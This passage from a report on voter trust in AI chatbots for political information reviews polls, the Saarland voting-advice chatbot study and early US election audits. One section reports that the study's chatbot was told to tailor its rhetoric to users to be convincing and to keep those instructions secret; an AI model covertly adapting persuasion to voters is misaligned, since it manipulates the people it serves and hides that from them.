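# Users' trust in AI systems for political information: reliability, unexplained answers and calibration

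## What calibrated trust means, and how many people ask chatbots about politics

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer questions in ordinary language. Voters ask them where a candidate stands on taxes, what a party promises, how to register and where to vote. A few ask them whom to vote for. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists have therefore begun to study when people believe a chatbot's answers about politics, and whether they believe the right answers more often than the wrong ones.

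In American polls, about half or more of respondents express little or no trust in AI for political information, yet the share who get news from chatbots is growing. Understanding this requires a basic idea of how chatbots produce answers and a few terms that distinguish what people say from what they do.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. A company sets those numbers by training the model on an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The company then trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. To reply to a user, the model computes a probability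 for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

The model does not look up facts during this procedure. Whatever it has learned about a senator's voting record is spread across its numerical parameters. It learns a good deal about subjects that thousands of pages repeat, very little about something one county website mentions once, and nothing about events after its training ended. If a county moved its polling places last month, a model asked for the nearest one may still produce a street address in the proper format, because an address normally follows such a question. The model nearly always gets grammar and tone right because they rest on patterns that occur millions of times in the training text, but the house number has no such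 support. Swenson and Sanders (2024) wrote in *Most Americans don’t trust AI, chatbots or search results* that predicting the most plausible next word lets a model respond on almost any topic and also leaves it "vulnerable to errors".

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. The program turns the user's question into one or more search queries, fetches pages, and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model still writes its answer word by word, but it can draw on those passages, and it often adds links. The AI summaries above Google and Bing search results work in much the same way. Searching helps most with recent and local facts, but it can also introduce errors. The search may return the deadline for the last election or for a neighboring state, and the model may drop a condition, merge two pages that disagree, or fill a gap from its training.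 It can also attach a link to a sentence that the linked page does not support. Researchers measure how often these errors occur through audits, in which they put prepared questions to a chatbot and grade the answers against checked facts.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A user trusts a chatbot to the extent that they are willing to accept what it says without checking. A chatbot is trustworthy to the extent that it deserves that trust, given its accuracy, fairness and openness about its limits. Reliance is acting on an answer, such as by repeating it to a friend or driving to an address it gives.

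The idea of trust as willingness comes from research on organizations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", whether or not the first party can monitor the second. People who read a chatbot's answer make themselves vulnerable by not checking it. A voter who confirms every answer on the county's website can use a chatbot without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues give a similar example, in which an employee cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal.

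Mayer and colleagues traced trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity, and each has a counterpart in conversations about politics. Ability is competence within a particular domain, and people may trust a chatbot in one domain but not another. Jim Duggan, a businessman in Alabama whom Swenson and Sanders interviewed, used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never have trusted a chatbot with a question about the presidential election. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so two voters with different ideas of fairness can read the same answer and disagree about whether the chatbot has integrity. Benevolence, which means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit, fits software least well. Doubts about it tend to concern the company that built the chatbot and what that company might gain. Mayer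 and colleagues were writing about people, and they limited their definition of trust to parties seen as acting with a will of their own.

In the early 2000s, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* extended the idea to machines, which then meant autopilots and factory controllers. They wrote that trust in automation can rest on performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and judged that trust based on only one of these can be fragile. A user who gets an unexplained answer, with neither the working nor the sources, has only performance to go by. Often the user can't observe even that, since few voters ever learn whether the chatbot had a candidate's position right.

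Lee and See distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior, and collected cases in which people relied on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation. Chatbot users can make either mistake, accepting wrong answers (overreliance) or rejecting right ones (underreliance).

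Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the reliability of the system and of each answer. Lee and See divided this into "calibration", the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities; "resolution", how finely trust distinguishes high capability from low; and "specificity", whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the machine as a whole. If a chatbot is right 19 times in 20 about national party platforms and 10 times in 20 about local voting rules, a user who trusts it moderately on everything has about the right level of trust on average, but too little for party platforms and too much for voting rules.

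### A worked example

The same problem arises within a single subject. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and two voters, Anna and Ben, each decide which to accept. Anna accepts 76 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, while Ben accepts 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Both accept 80% of the answers, which matches the chatbot's accuracy, so both have the right overall level of trust.

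Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that users accept, and underreliance is the share of right answers that they reject.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Overreliance | 4 of 20 = 20% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Underreliance | 4 of 80 = 5% | 16 of 80 = 20% |
| Right answers among those accepted | 76 of 80 = 95% | 64 of 80 = 80% |
| Correct decisions (right accepted, wrong rejected) | 92 | 68 |

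Ben accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so his decisions have nothing to do with whether an answer is right. He would have done better to believe everything, which would have given him 80 correct decisions, because he rejects 16 right answers and only 4 wrong ones. Anna rejects as many answers as Ben does, but most of the ones she rejects are wrong.

Anna and Ben would probably give a pollster the same answer about how far they trust the chatbot. A campaign to raise or lower trust in all its answers would not help Ben judge them as Anna does. If he became warier and accepted only half of all answers, still at random, his overreliance would fall from 80% to 50%, but his underreliance would rise from 20% to 50%. To do what Anna does, a user needs a way to tell good answers from bad, such as prior knowledge, a useful source to check or a warning that appears when an answer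 is unreliable.

The example simplifies two things that matter for real voters. Some mistakes do more harm than others. A wrong polling place can lose someone their vote, whereas needlessly doubting a correct summary of a candidate's views takes a few minutes. Reliance is also often a matter of degree, as Lee and See observed of automation generally. People half-believe an answer, or look up the part that surprises them.

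### How many people use chatbots for politics

From October 12 to 18, 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed a random sample of 5,273 US adults about the November midterm elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% were using chatbots for information about those elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), by staff at the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reported that 76% of the 427 respondents who used chatbots this way had looked for candidates' positions and 71% had checked something they had heard or read elsewhere. Forty percent (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for, and the same share asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. The margin of error for the 427 chatbot users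 was plus or minus 5.7 percentage points.

*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a higher figure for a broader question. In another Pew survey, which ran from August 24 to 30, 15% of US adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% said they never did. Among those who ever got news this way, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. That percentage reflects only errors people noticed, or thought they noticed, so it cannot serve as an error rate. A rise in it could even be good news if it meant that users were getting better at spotting errors.

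Other surveys asked different questions of different groups. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) described the results of a nationally representative survey by the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis. The polling company Change Research interviewed registered voters for Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), and Verasight, another polling company, published its own results in *Views on AI in elections* (2026). In Britain, *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) reported a survey by researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE), and *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey of people in Scotland in the week before the Scottish Parliament election.

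| Source | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green | 5,273 US adults, October 2026 | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Haner | US adults, August 2026 | Getting news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
| Caucus AI | 1,892 US registered voters, May 2026 | Very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
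| Shin | 2,954 Americans, October 2025 | Got political information from a chatbot in the past week | about 20% |
| Yousefi and colleagues | 2,137 UK adults, 2026 | Use chatbots to find political information | 20.3% |
| Luxton and colleagues | People in Scotland, 2026 | Did not answer "never" about using chatbots for the election | 29% |
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, March 2026 | Did not answer "never" about using chatbots to learn about politics | 44% |

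Much of the variation in these estimates comes from how surveys define use. Shin asked the 682 people who had got political information from a chatbot in the past week what they had used chatbots for, and only 33% chose finding information about politics. The rest had presumably come across it while doing something else. A third of Shin's two in ten is about 7%, close to Pew's 8% for people who were deliberately looking for election information. At the other end of the table, Verasight's question assumed use. It began "When using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" and asked for the reason, with "never" as one of the possible answers. That wording makes it easier for people to admit the habit, and may also lead some to claim it when they don't have it.

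The choice of denominator matters as much. Pew's 8% of adults is also 15% of chatbot users, since only about half of American adults use chatbots. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after Britain's general election of July 2024. In it, 32% of chatbot users had used a chatbot to research the election, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters.

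The samples also differ. Pew recruits its panel at random, though only 3% of those it originally approached remain after all refusals and dropouts. The LSE team matched its sample to the British population by age, gender and ethnicity, and 93.1% of it had used a chatbot. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 51% of adults did not use chatbots in February. Countries and questions differ, but a sample in which nearly everyone has tried a chatbot will overstate political use in a population where many have not. If only half of the LSE respondents had ever used one, and those users had the same habits, the 20.3% would fall to about 11%. The LSE team's suggestion that political use may have more than doubled since July 2024 therefore needs caution. It rests on a comparison with an earlier study, in which 9% of UK adults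 named chatbots as a source of political information, and the team notes that the two samples differ. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, includes fake respondents among polling's general problems, and surveys that anyone can join online are the most exposed to them.

These figures all miss people who read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in Pew's August survey, 77% of US adults came across such summaries at least sometimes, and 59% did so often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. The number of those summaries that concern politics is unknown. But 62% of the voters in the Caucus AI poll expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and in the LSE survey more people got political information from Google's AI summaries (24.6%)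 than from chatbots.

### How much people say they trust the answers

Stated trust is low in every American poll, though how low depends on the question. Shin asked how much of the time people trust political information from various sources. Only 12% trusted chatbots most of the time or just about always, compared with 20% for social media and 37% for newspapers, television and radio. More than half almost never trusted chatbots. In June 2026 the polling company Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people for The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) and found that 57% of voters trusted AI "not very much" or "not at all" to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. That question combines accuracy and bias, so a voter who thinks chatbots get their facts right but lean to one side has to give the same answer as a voter who thinks they make things up.

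Two polls by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC allow a rough comparison over time. In 2024, Swenson and Sanders reported that about two-thirds of US adults were not very or not at all confident that AI, chatbots or search results gave reliable and factual information. *State of the Facts 2026* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that this share had fallen to 49%. Only 9% were extremely or very confident, so the shift was mostly from distrust to the middle of the scale. The newer poll interviewed 1,036 adults and had a margin of error of 4.1 points, so sampling error alone can't explain the fall. It is less clear how much views of chatbots in particular have changed, because the question also covers search results.

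In Scotland, Luxton and colleagues found that 13% of respondents considered AI's political information completely or very accurate, and 40% thought it biased. By contrast, respondents to the LSE survey generally judged the political information they got from AI to be mostly or completely accurate and politically neutral, and for each type of use fewer than 2% called it completely inaccurate. The most likely explanation is that the two groups had different experience with chatbots. Nearly all of the LSE sample had used chatbots, and the survey asked about particular uses, whereas 71% of the Scottish sample had never used one for the election and were judging by reputation. Experience does not always increase confidence, though, since belief that AI is biased was strongest among Scots aged 16 to 34, who used it most.

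People also trust AI much less for advice than for information. The LSE respondents were fairly trusting of most kinds of political information from AI but not of help with voting decisions; 4.5% had used AI to help them choose and 14.1% were open to doing so. In a Verasight survey, 63% of Americans said they would not be comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for in the midterms.

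People who distrust AI do not necessarily trust anyone else more. Caucus AI asked voters whether AI tools or the candidates themselves were a more accurate source of information about candidates. Of those voters, 36% chose the candidates and 14% chose AI tools, but another 36% said neither was accurate.

### Why stated distrust says little about a particular answer

Pollsters ask people how much they trust AI chatbots in general, but a voter reading a chatbot's answer has to judge one claim, perhaps with a link to a government website, and may have no better information. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and they list time and effort among the other factors. Their examples are operators who trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. A voter could also distrust chatbots but accept an answer because checking it would take longer than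 the question seems worth. Only 20% of Americans told AP-NORC that it is easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. Lee and See also cite research on trust between people, which found no reliable relationship between general trust and trust in a specific person. Whether the same is true of chatbots has to be tested, but the finding gives little reason to expect that someone's general answer in a poll will predict what they do with a specific answer from a chatbot.

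Half of American adults do not use chatbots, so there is no reliance to predict among them, and their distrust takes the form of staying away. Among people who do use chatbots, fact-checking is one of the most common political purposes, and it ranked first in both the Verasight and LSE surveys. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim on social media is true seems to rely on it heavily, unless they then compare its answer with other sources. None of the polls recorded whether people made that comparison. The LSE team came closest by asking people who had looked up a politician whether the answer had changed their attitude. Just under 20% said yes, split almost evenly between warmer and cooler attitudes, but Yousefi and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports.

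To find out what people do with answers, researchers need a different kind of study, in which they show users answers, knowing which are right, and record which ones the users accept. A poll respondent who ticks "not very much" might behave like either Anna or Ben in such a study.

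## Why German voters held back trust from a voting advice chatbot

In the week before Germans voted in the European Parliament election of June 9, 2024, researchers at Saarland University gave 331 people a chatbot to help them prepare. They surveyed everyone afterwards and interviewed ten of them by phone. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) summed up the obstacles to trust as "unreliable, opaque and directionless". Yet 56.1% of survey respondents gave the chatbot's accuracy one of the top two marks on a seven-point scale, and none of the ten interviewees could recall a specific mistake. The researchers did not grade the chatbot's answers, so it is unknown whether it made any mistakes.

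### What a voting advice application does

The researchers modeled their chatbot on voting advice applications, websites and apps that compare a user's policy views with those of parties or candidates. The best-known German one is Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) has offered since 2002. Users can agree or disagree with each of 38 policy statements, stay neutral or skip it, and they can give some topics double weight, according to heise online's *Less than two weeks until the election* (2025). The program then shows how closely each party matches their answers. According to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen* (2026), academics, civic educators and young voters develop the statements, and the parties alone supply their positions and reasons. The agency describes the result as a first orientation, not a voting recommendation.

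Germans used the voting advice application Wahl-O-Mat 14.8 million times before the 2024 European election, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Europawahl endet mit Nutzungsrekord* (2024). The number of users was smaller because many people fill it out more than once. In post-election surveys from 15 democracies, the share of respondents who had used such a tool in the most recent elections ranged from 20% in Switzerland to 68% in Finland (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?*, 2026). Users are still mostly young, educated, interested in politics and left-leaning. A meta-analysis of 22 studies, cited in *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)*, concluded that these tools raise turnout, influence vote choice and add modestly to knowledge.

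Many users don't fully understand the statements, however. Kamoen and Liebrecht (2022), in *I Need a CAVAA*, cite earlier Dutch research in which users had trouble with about one statement in five because they did not know a term or the current policy. They looked it up online in only 1.4% of these cases, and otherwise guessed the meaning or chose "neutral" or "no opinion". The results page can also be hard to read. One of the Saarland interviewees compared Wahl-O-Mat's to "a wall of text", and another looked only at the percentages. The main argument for building a chatbot is that it can explain a term as soon as a user has trouble with it.

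Conventional tools aren't neutral either. Stockinger, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe*, cite research in which recommendations differed by up to 90% depending on the formula for the distance between voter and party. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes similar findings for the Swiss tool Smartvote, where small choices about questions and weights could change the advice substantially. But the makers of these tools nearly always publish their method. A Wahl-O-Mat user who gets a surprising result can check how each party answered each statement.

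### How the Saarland chatbot worked

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that Zhu and colleagues wrote in German. They gave it no documents to retrieve from, to avoid complexity that might affect how people perceived the truthfulness and bias of language models. Whatever it wrote about a party therefore came from its training.

Each conversation had two phases. The chatbot first invited users to introduce themselves and say what they were unsure about, and they could then ask anything about the election. After three exchanges, or sooner if the user had no more questions, it moved to a format closer to Wahl-O-Mat. Users picked at least three of 15 parties and several of ten topics. The chatbot wrote a policy proposal on which the chosen parties differed, asked for a yes, no or maybe, and explained how the answer compared with each party's position. After ten proposals, it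 ranked the parties.

A party gained a point when it and the user agreed on a proposal, lost a point when they disagreed, and got nothing when either was neutral. A user who agreed with a party on six proposals, disagreed on three and answered "maybe" to one would give it a score of 3, on a scale from −10 to 10. The instructions left everything to the language model, including keeping the running total.

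| | Wahl-O-Mat | Saarland chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 38, the same for every user | 10, new in each conversation |
| Author of the statements | Academics, civic educators and young voters | GPT-4o |
| Source of the parties' positions | The parties | GPT-4o's training |
| User's options | Agree, disagree, neutral or skip | Yes, no or maybe, with room for comments and questions |
| Reasons for a party's position | The party's own words | The model's account |

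Zhu and colleagues recruited their participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The median age was 30, 48% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 49% used a chatbot every week. They averaged 3.8 on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). The Greens were the favorite party of 23.6%, about twice the party's share of the German vote. The center-right CDU/CSU, which won the election with 30%, was the favorite of 6.9%. This group looks much more like the usual audience of a voting advice application than the German electorate. Older and more conservative voters might well have reacted differently.

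Most participants also saw only part of the tool. The median session lasted about ten minutes, and only 39% responded to all ten proposals. The rest never reached the final ranking, so their opinions concern the chatbot's explanations more than its advice. Prolific pays a fixed amount per task, which gave people little reason to stay.

### Earlier mistakes by other chatbots

Interviewees who doubted the chatbot's reliability were usually thinking of other chatbots. One would not trust chatbots completely because ChatGPT had explained a piece of mathematics in a way that was "only half right in the end". Another would never rely on a chatbot blindly, "especially when it comes to things like elections". A third, who distrusts digital sources in general and checks several of them, thought it very risky to rely on a chatbot alone. The interviewees agreed that such a tool should help voters start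 their preparation but not finish it. Many added that users should check the answers themselves.

This is a sensible general policy, but it does little to calibrate trust. Like Ben in the earlier example, a user can become warier of every answer without getting better at spotting the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues found that most interviewees knew that language models have limitations, but few questioned what this chatbot told them.

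Checking would solve the problem if people did it, but the researchers did not observe whether anyone did, and the 1.4% in the Dutch research suggests that few people do. The interviewees may also have sounded more cautious than they had been when using the chatbot. Every participant read a disclaimer about the chatbot's limitations and possible misinformation before leaving the survey, and this may explain some of the caution in the later interviews.

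### Answers without sources

Nine of the ten interviewees explicitly asked for references. One explained that people who did not trust the bot could then read the original themselves. Some held back trust even though they had noticed no obvious errors, because they could not see where the answers came from. One said, "I don't know what it has been given as training data."

Users who cannot recognize a chatbot's mistakes learn almost nothing from finding none, so it can be reasonable for them to distrust it anyway. They need some view of how the system works, which Lee and See called process, and this chatbot offered none. The researchers had deliberately built it without retrieval, so the wish for references is partly a reaction to that decision. Later studies have tested whether links help people judge an answer better or just make them more inclined to believe it.

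Other interviewees were more concerned about the people behind the chatbot. One wanted to know whether they had vested interests, and another suggested that an outside company should check the system and certify it as neutral. References would not have answered these concerns. In the instructions printed in their appendix, Zhu and colleagues told the model to tailor its rhetoric to the user's demographic information and preferences "to make your statements convincing". They also told it to keep its instructions secret and, if asked, to call itself a helpful chatbot explaining the political landscape. Nothing suggests that the researchers favored a party, but a user could have followed a link for every claim without learning that the chatbot was adapting its rhetoric to them.

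### Not knowing what to ask

The third obstacle was lack of direction, by which Zhu and colleagues mean that users got too little guidance on what to ask. One interviewee thought that the invitation to ask anything could leave users lost. He said that most people are relatively uninformed and that "you have to know what questions you want to know".

He was describing other people. He was 31, had a master's degree and rated his own interest in politics at the top of the scale. Another interviewee with high political interest had the opposite complaint, that the chatbot kept inviting him to discuss things he had already researched, and he felt "rather overwhelmed". In the survey, participants with moderately low confidence in their ability to take part in politics were more likely than the most confident to report that they had learned a lot. Participants without a degree were also more likely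 to report this than those with a master's or higher. These results suggest that the open format was not too difficult for less informed users, although they are based on participants' own estimates of what they learned.

The chat logs give this worry some support. Participants asked 555 questions in the open phase, but 138 were irrelevant to the election, such as "Hello, how are you today?" That leaves about 1.3 relevant questions per person. Participants may not have known what to ask, or they may have wanted to finish a paid task. The design also limited the number of relevant questions, because the chatbot began by asking people to introduce themselves and moved on after three exchanges.

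Kamoen and Liebrecht's 2020 Dutch experiment offers better evidence. Their chatbot accompanied 20 policy statements and gave answers the researchers had written in advance. They recruited 180 participants through social media and randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The first had buttons for asking about a term's meaning or the current state of affairs, the second had only a box for typing questions, and the third had both. The researchers counted the requests for information in 30 randomly chosen conversations with each version.

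| Version | Meaning of a term | Current state of affairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 92 | 120 | 212 |
| Both: requests by button | 112 | 128 | 240 |
| Both: typed requests | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Text box only | 61 | 29 | 90 |

People asked for information more than twice as often when they could click buttons as when they could only type, and when they could do either, they almost never typed. Kamoen and Liebrecht put this down to effort, since clicking is easier than writing a question. But effort can't easily explain why, without buttons, questions about terms fell by a third while questions about the current state of affairs fell by three quarters. People notice an unfamiliar word on the screen, but nothing there shows them that they are missing the background to a policy. The Saarland interviewee had something very similar in mind. The additional requests did not clearly help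 people learn, since scores on a short test of political knowledge did not differ significantly between the versions.

### What users trusted anyway

Most interviewees, including some with a negative view of AI, said they trusted the Saarland chatbot to some degree. They mentioned its professional manner, coherent arguments and detailed replies, and one was impressed by its "scientific" tone. A language model writes this way whether or not its facts are right, so these qualities can't help a user tell good answers from bad.

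Some also trusted the chatbot because its party recommendations agreed with the results of their earlier preparation. This is better evidence, for example if Wahl-O-Mat, which relies on the parties' own answers, had already put the same party first, but it is much weaker if the chatbot had picked up the user's preferences during the conversation and repeated them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot that agreed with them, or one that stayed balanced, more than one that opposed them.

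Both problems arose with a 45-year-old interviewee who disliked AI and had never used this kind of chatbot. This person accepted the recommendations at face value because the chatbot seemed competent. They recognized warning signs only in hindsight, after a reminder that it might be wrong. The main sign was that it had echoed their opinions and never disagreed. This is a single case, but the person's general distrust of AI, the kind that polls measure, did not stop them from accepting the chatbot's recommendations uncritically.

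The survey ratings were favorable too. The median participant gave 5 out of 7 for gaining a better understanding of the political landscape, and 4 out of 5 for the likelihood of using such a chatbot again. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether using Wahl-O-Mat or reading a party leaflet would have done as well. The ratings were also related to participants' existing attitudes toward AI. Compared with participants who thought AI writing tools were bad for society, those who thought they were good had about three times the odds of reporting a higher knowledge gain and nearly five times the odds of being more willing to use the chatbot again.

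### Whether the chatbot deserved that trust

Other tests give some idea of how accurate a model of that time would have been. Chalkidis (2024), in *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation*, asked the model Mixtral to predict parties' answers to the questionnaire of a European voting advice application for the same election. Mixtral was right 82% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across political groups. GPT-4o may have done better or worse. If its accuracy varied as much, the chatbot's reliability would have depended on which parties a user chose, and users had no way of knowing this.

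They were also unlikely to see the errors that are easiest to prove. Of the 555 questions in the open phase, only 23 concerned voting procedures or local matters, such as where to vote in a particular district. Voters would discover on election day that they had been given the wrong polling place, but they might never notice a slightly wrong account of a party's climate policy.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with several newer models, so the study can't show how well a current chatbot would perform. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested a more recent model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using the survey answers of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Each had given a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Gemini received these numbers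 and had to recommend a party.

For comparison, Atkinson and Saproza calculated which party was closest to each voter, using political scientists' ratings of where the parties stand. The measure is

congruence = −Σ (importance × |voter's position − party's position|),

with the sum running over the three issues. If a voter stands at 9 on immigration and a party at 7, the gap takes 10 points off when the voter gives the issue an importance of 5, and only 2 points when the importance is 1. The party with the score nearest to zero is the best match.

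Gemini chose the same party as this calculation for just under 70% of the voters. For just over half, its choice was a better match than the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it was a worse one. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD more often than the calculation did (to 29% of voters, against 19%) and the far-left Die Linke less often (2%, against 5%). Most of its mistakes were between parties in the same political camp, for example choosing the AfD where the calculation gave the CDU/CSU.

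A user would have trouble noticing such a mistake. Someone who wants less immigration will probably find a recommendation of the AfD plausible, even if the CDU/CSU is closer to their views overall. The ten Saarland interviewees might also have missed such errors. Atkinson and Saproza could not say why Gemini favored the AfD, and they consider this opacity a reason to doubt the value of such advice. Their test was limited, since it covered three issues, presented the voters' views as numbers in batches of 20 people, and used experts' ratings, which are only one way of placing the parties.

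### Who saw a political slant

Most Saarland participants thought the chatbot presented and compared the parties in a balanced way, but 9.9% thought it showed certain parties somewhat more positively than others, and 1.6% thought it showed them much more positively.

The further right people placed themselves, the more likely they were to see a slant. Each step to the right on the 11-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting more bias by 1.32, so five steps multiplied them by about four. If 10% of the people at position 3 saw a slant, the model would predict about 31% at position 8. These numbers are rough because fewer than 40 people reported any slant and the sample included few right-wing people. Given the standard error, the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.6 per step.

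Users were not asked which parties the chatbot favored. Right-leaning users may have noticed a real tilt, since earlier studies had found left-leaning answers in several language models, and Zhu and colleagues had trouble getting theirs to produce consistently conservative arguments. Or they may have perceived a tilt because they expected one. Perceived bias does not show which way a system actually leans. Gemini recommended the AfD too often, contrary to the usual suspicion that models lean left, although it was a different model doing a different task. Whatever its cause, the pattern matters for a public service, because a tool that conservatives find biased will mainly serve the people who already dominate its audience.

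### The MATCH model and what to change

Zhu and colleagues based their proposals for a more trustworthy chatbot on MATCH, a framework from Liao and Sundar's *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022). The name stands for model, affordances, trustworthiness cues and heuristics, and the framework describes how a system's qualities shape a user's judgment of it.

The process starts with three attributes of the model: its ability, the intentions behind it and the integrity of the way it works. These correspond to ability, benevolence and integrity in Mayer and colleagues' account of trust. Users can't see these attributes directly, so they rely on cues from affordances, the features through which they can learn about a system or act on it. Affordances include the answers themselves, explanations, accuracy figures, the screen design and the settings users can change. A user may examine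 a cue carefully or apply a heuristic, a mental shortcut such as "an official body approved it, so it must be sound". People tend to use shortcuts when they lack the knowledge or motivation to examine cues carefully.

Liao and Sundar illustrate this with an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses. A doctor can judge a suggestion on its merits, but a patient can't and may trust it because it confirms what they already suspected. Patients may also trust the app more because it looks sleek and talks like a chatbot, though neither shows how good the diagnoses are. Most voters who ask about the platforms of 15 parties are in the patient's position, and the Saarland chatbot's "scientific" tone raised trust much as the app's sleek design may.

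Liao and Sundar call a cue "warranted" if the system's makers use it truthfully, it reflects a real attribute of the model, and it leads users to trust the system about as much as it deserves. To test the last condition, researchers have to vary the quality of the system and see whether trust changes with it. The Saarland study used one chatbot of unknown accuracy, so it could show which cues people noticed but not whether any of them were warranted. Liao and Sundar also recommend cues that take the makers some effort to provide, such as a record of outside audits, because a dishonest company would find them harder to fake than a confident tone, which takes no effort.

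Zhu and colleagues want developers to disclose training data, cite primary sources, show the steps of the model's reasoning, and explain who built the chatbot and how to use it safely. They also suggest a diverse oversight committee, independent audits, and certification by auditors or electoral commissions, so that users can rely on institutions they already trust. Certification suits voters who will never check a source, but those voters then depend on the certifier's judgment. If the audit covers only neutrality, for instance, they may take the seal to mean that the facts are right too.

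For users who don't know what to ask, the researchers propose clearer guidance, buttons, and a choice of how much detail to get. They also want the chatbot to ask people why they hold a view and to present counterarguments, partly to stop it from simply agreeing with everyone. They did not test any of these changes, but the Dutch experiment supports using buttons to get people to ask for more information. A chatbot that cites its sources soon came into use. *wahl.chat*, described in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025), opened a few weeks before the federal election of February 2025 and drew its answers from party manifestos and other documents.

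## Audits of chatbot answers before the 2026 US midterm elections

Nobody graded the Saarland chatbot's answers, so it is unknown whether its users doubted it too much or too little. The evidence is much better for the chatbots Americans used before the midterms of November 3, 2026. Between September 2025 and October 2026, at least six teams asked them the kinds of questions voters ask and checked the answers. The published failure rates range from 0% to 90%, mostly because the teams asked different questions and counted different things as failures. The findings are otherwise fairly consistent. Chatbots usually got basic facts right and rejected myths about election fraud, but they often went wrong on rules that were local, conditional or new, and on who was on the ballot at a particular address.

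### How to audit a chatbot

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) documents in unusual detail an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online manipulation. After consulting current and former election officials, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten states. Seven were the same in every state, such as whether people can vote by mail, and eight concerned the state's own rules. Five more questions per state contained a false or misleading claim, for example about noncitizens voting. The researchers put each state's 20 questions to six models in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses.

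An audit's score depends heavily on which questions it asks. The ISD team picked states partly because their rules had changed recently or were the subject of lawsuits, and it warns that the results describe these harder cases, not the whole country. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). These questions are closer to what people type, but they cover fewer of the unusual situations in which voters most need help.

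Auditors also need an answer key. Before grading, the ISD researchers used official websites to write an answer to each ordinary question, then checked it against reports of lawsuits and new laws. Each answer included deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes as well as the basic information. A more thorough key lowers scores because there is more for a chatbot to leave out.

The team then sorted the answers into four grades:

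- accurate, specific and clear
- ambiguous or incomplete, where the core is right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected
- outdated
- verifiably inaccurate.

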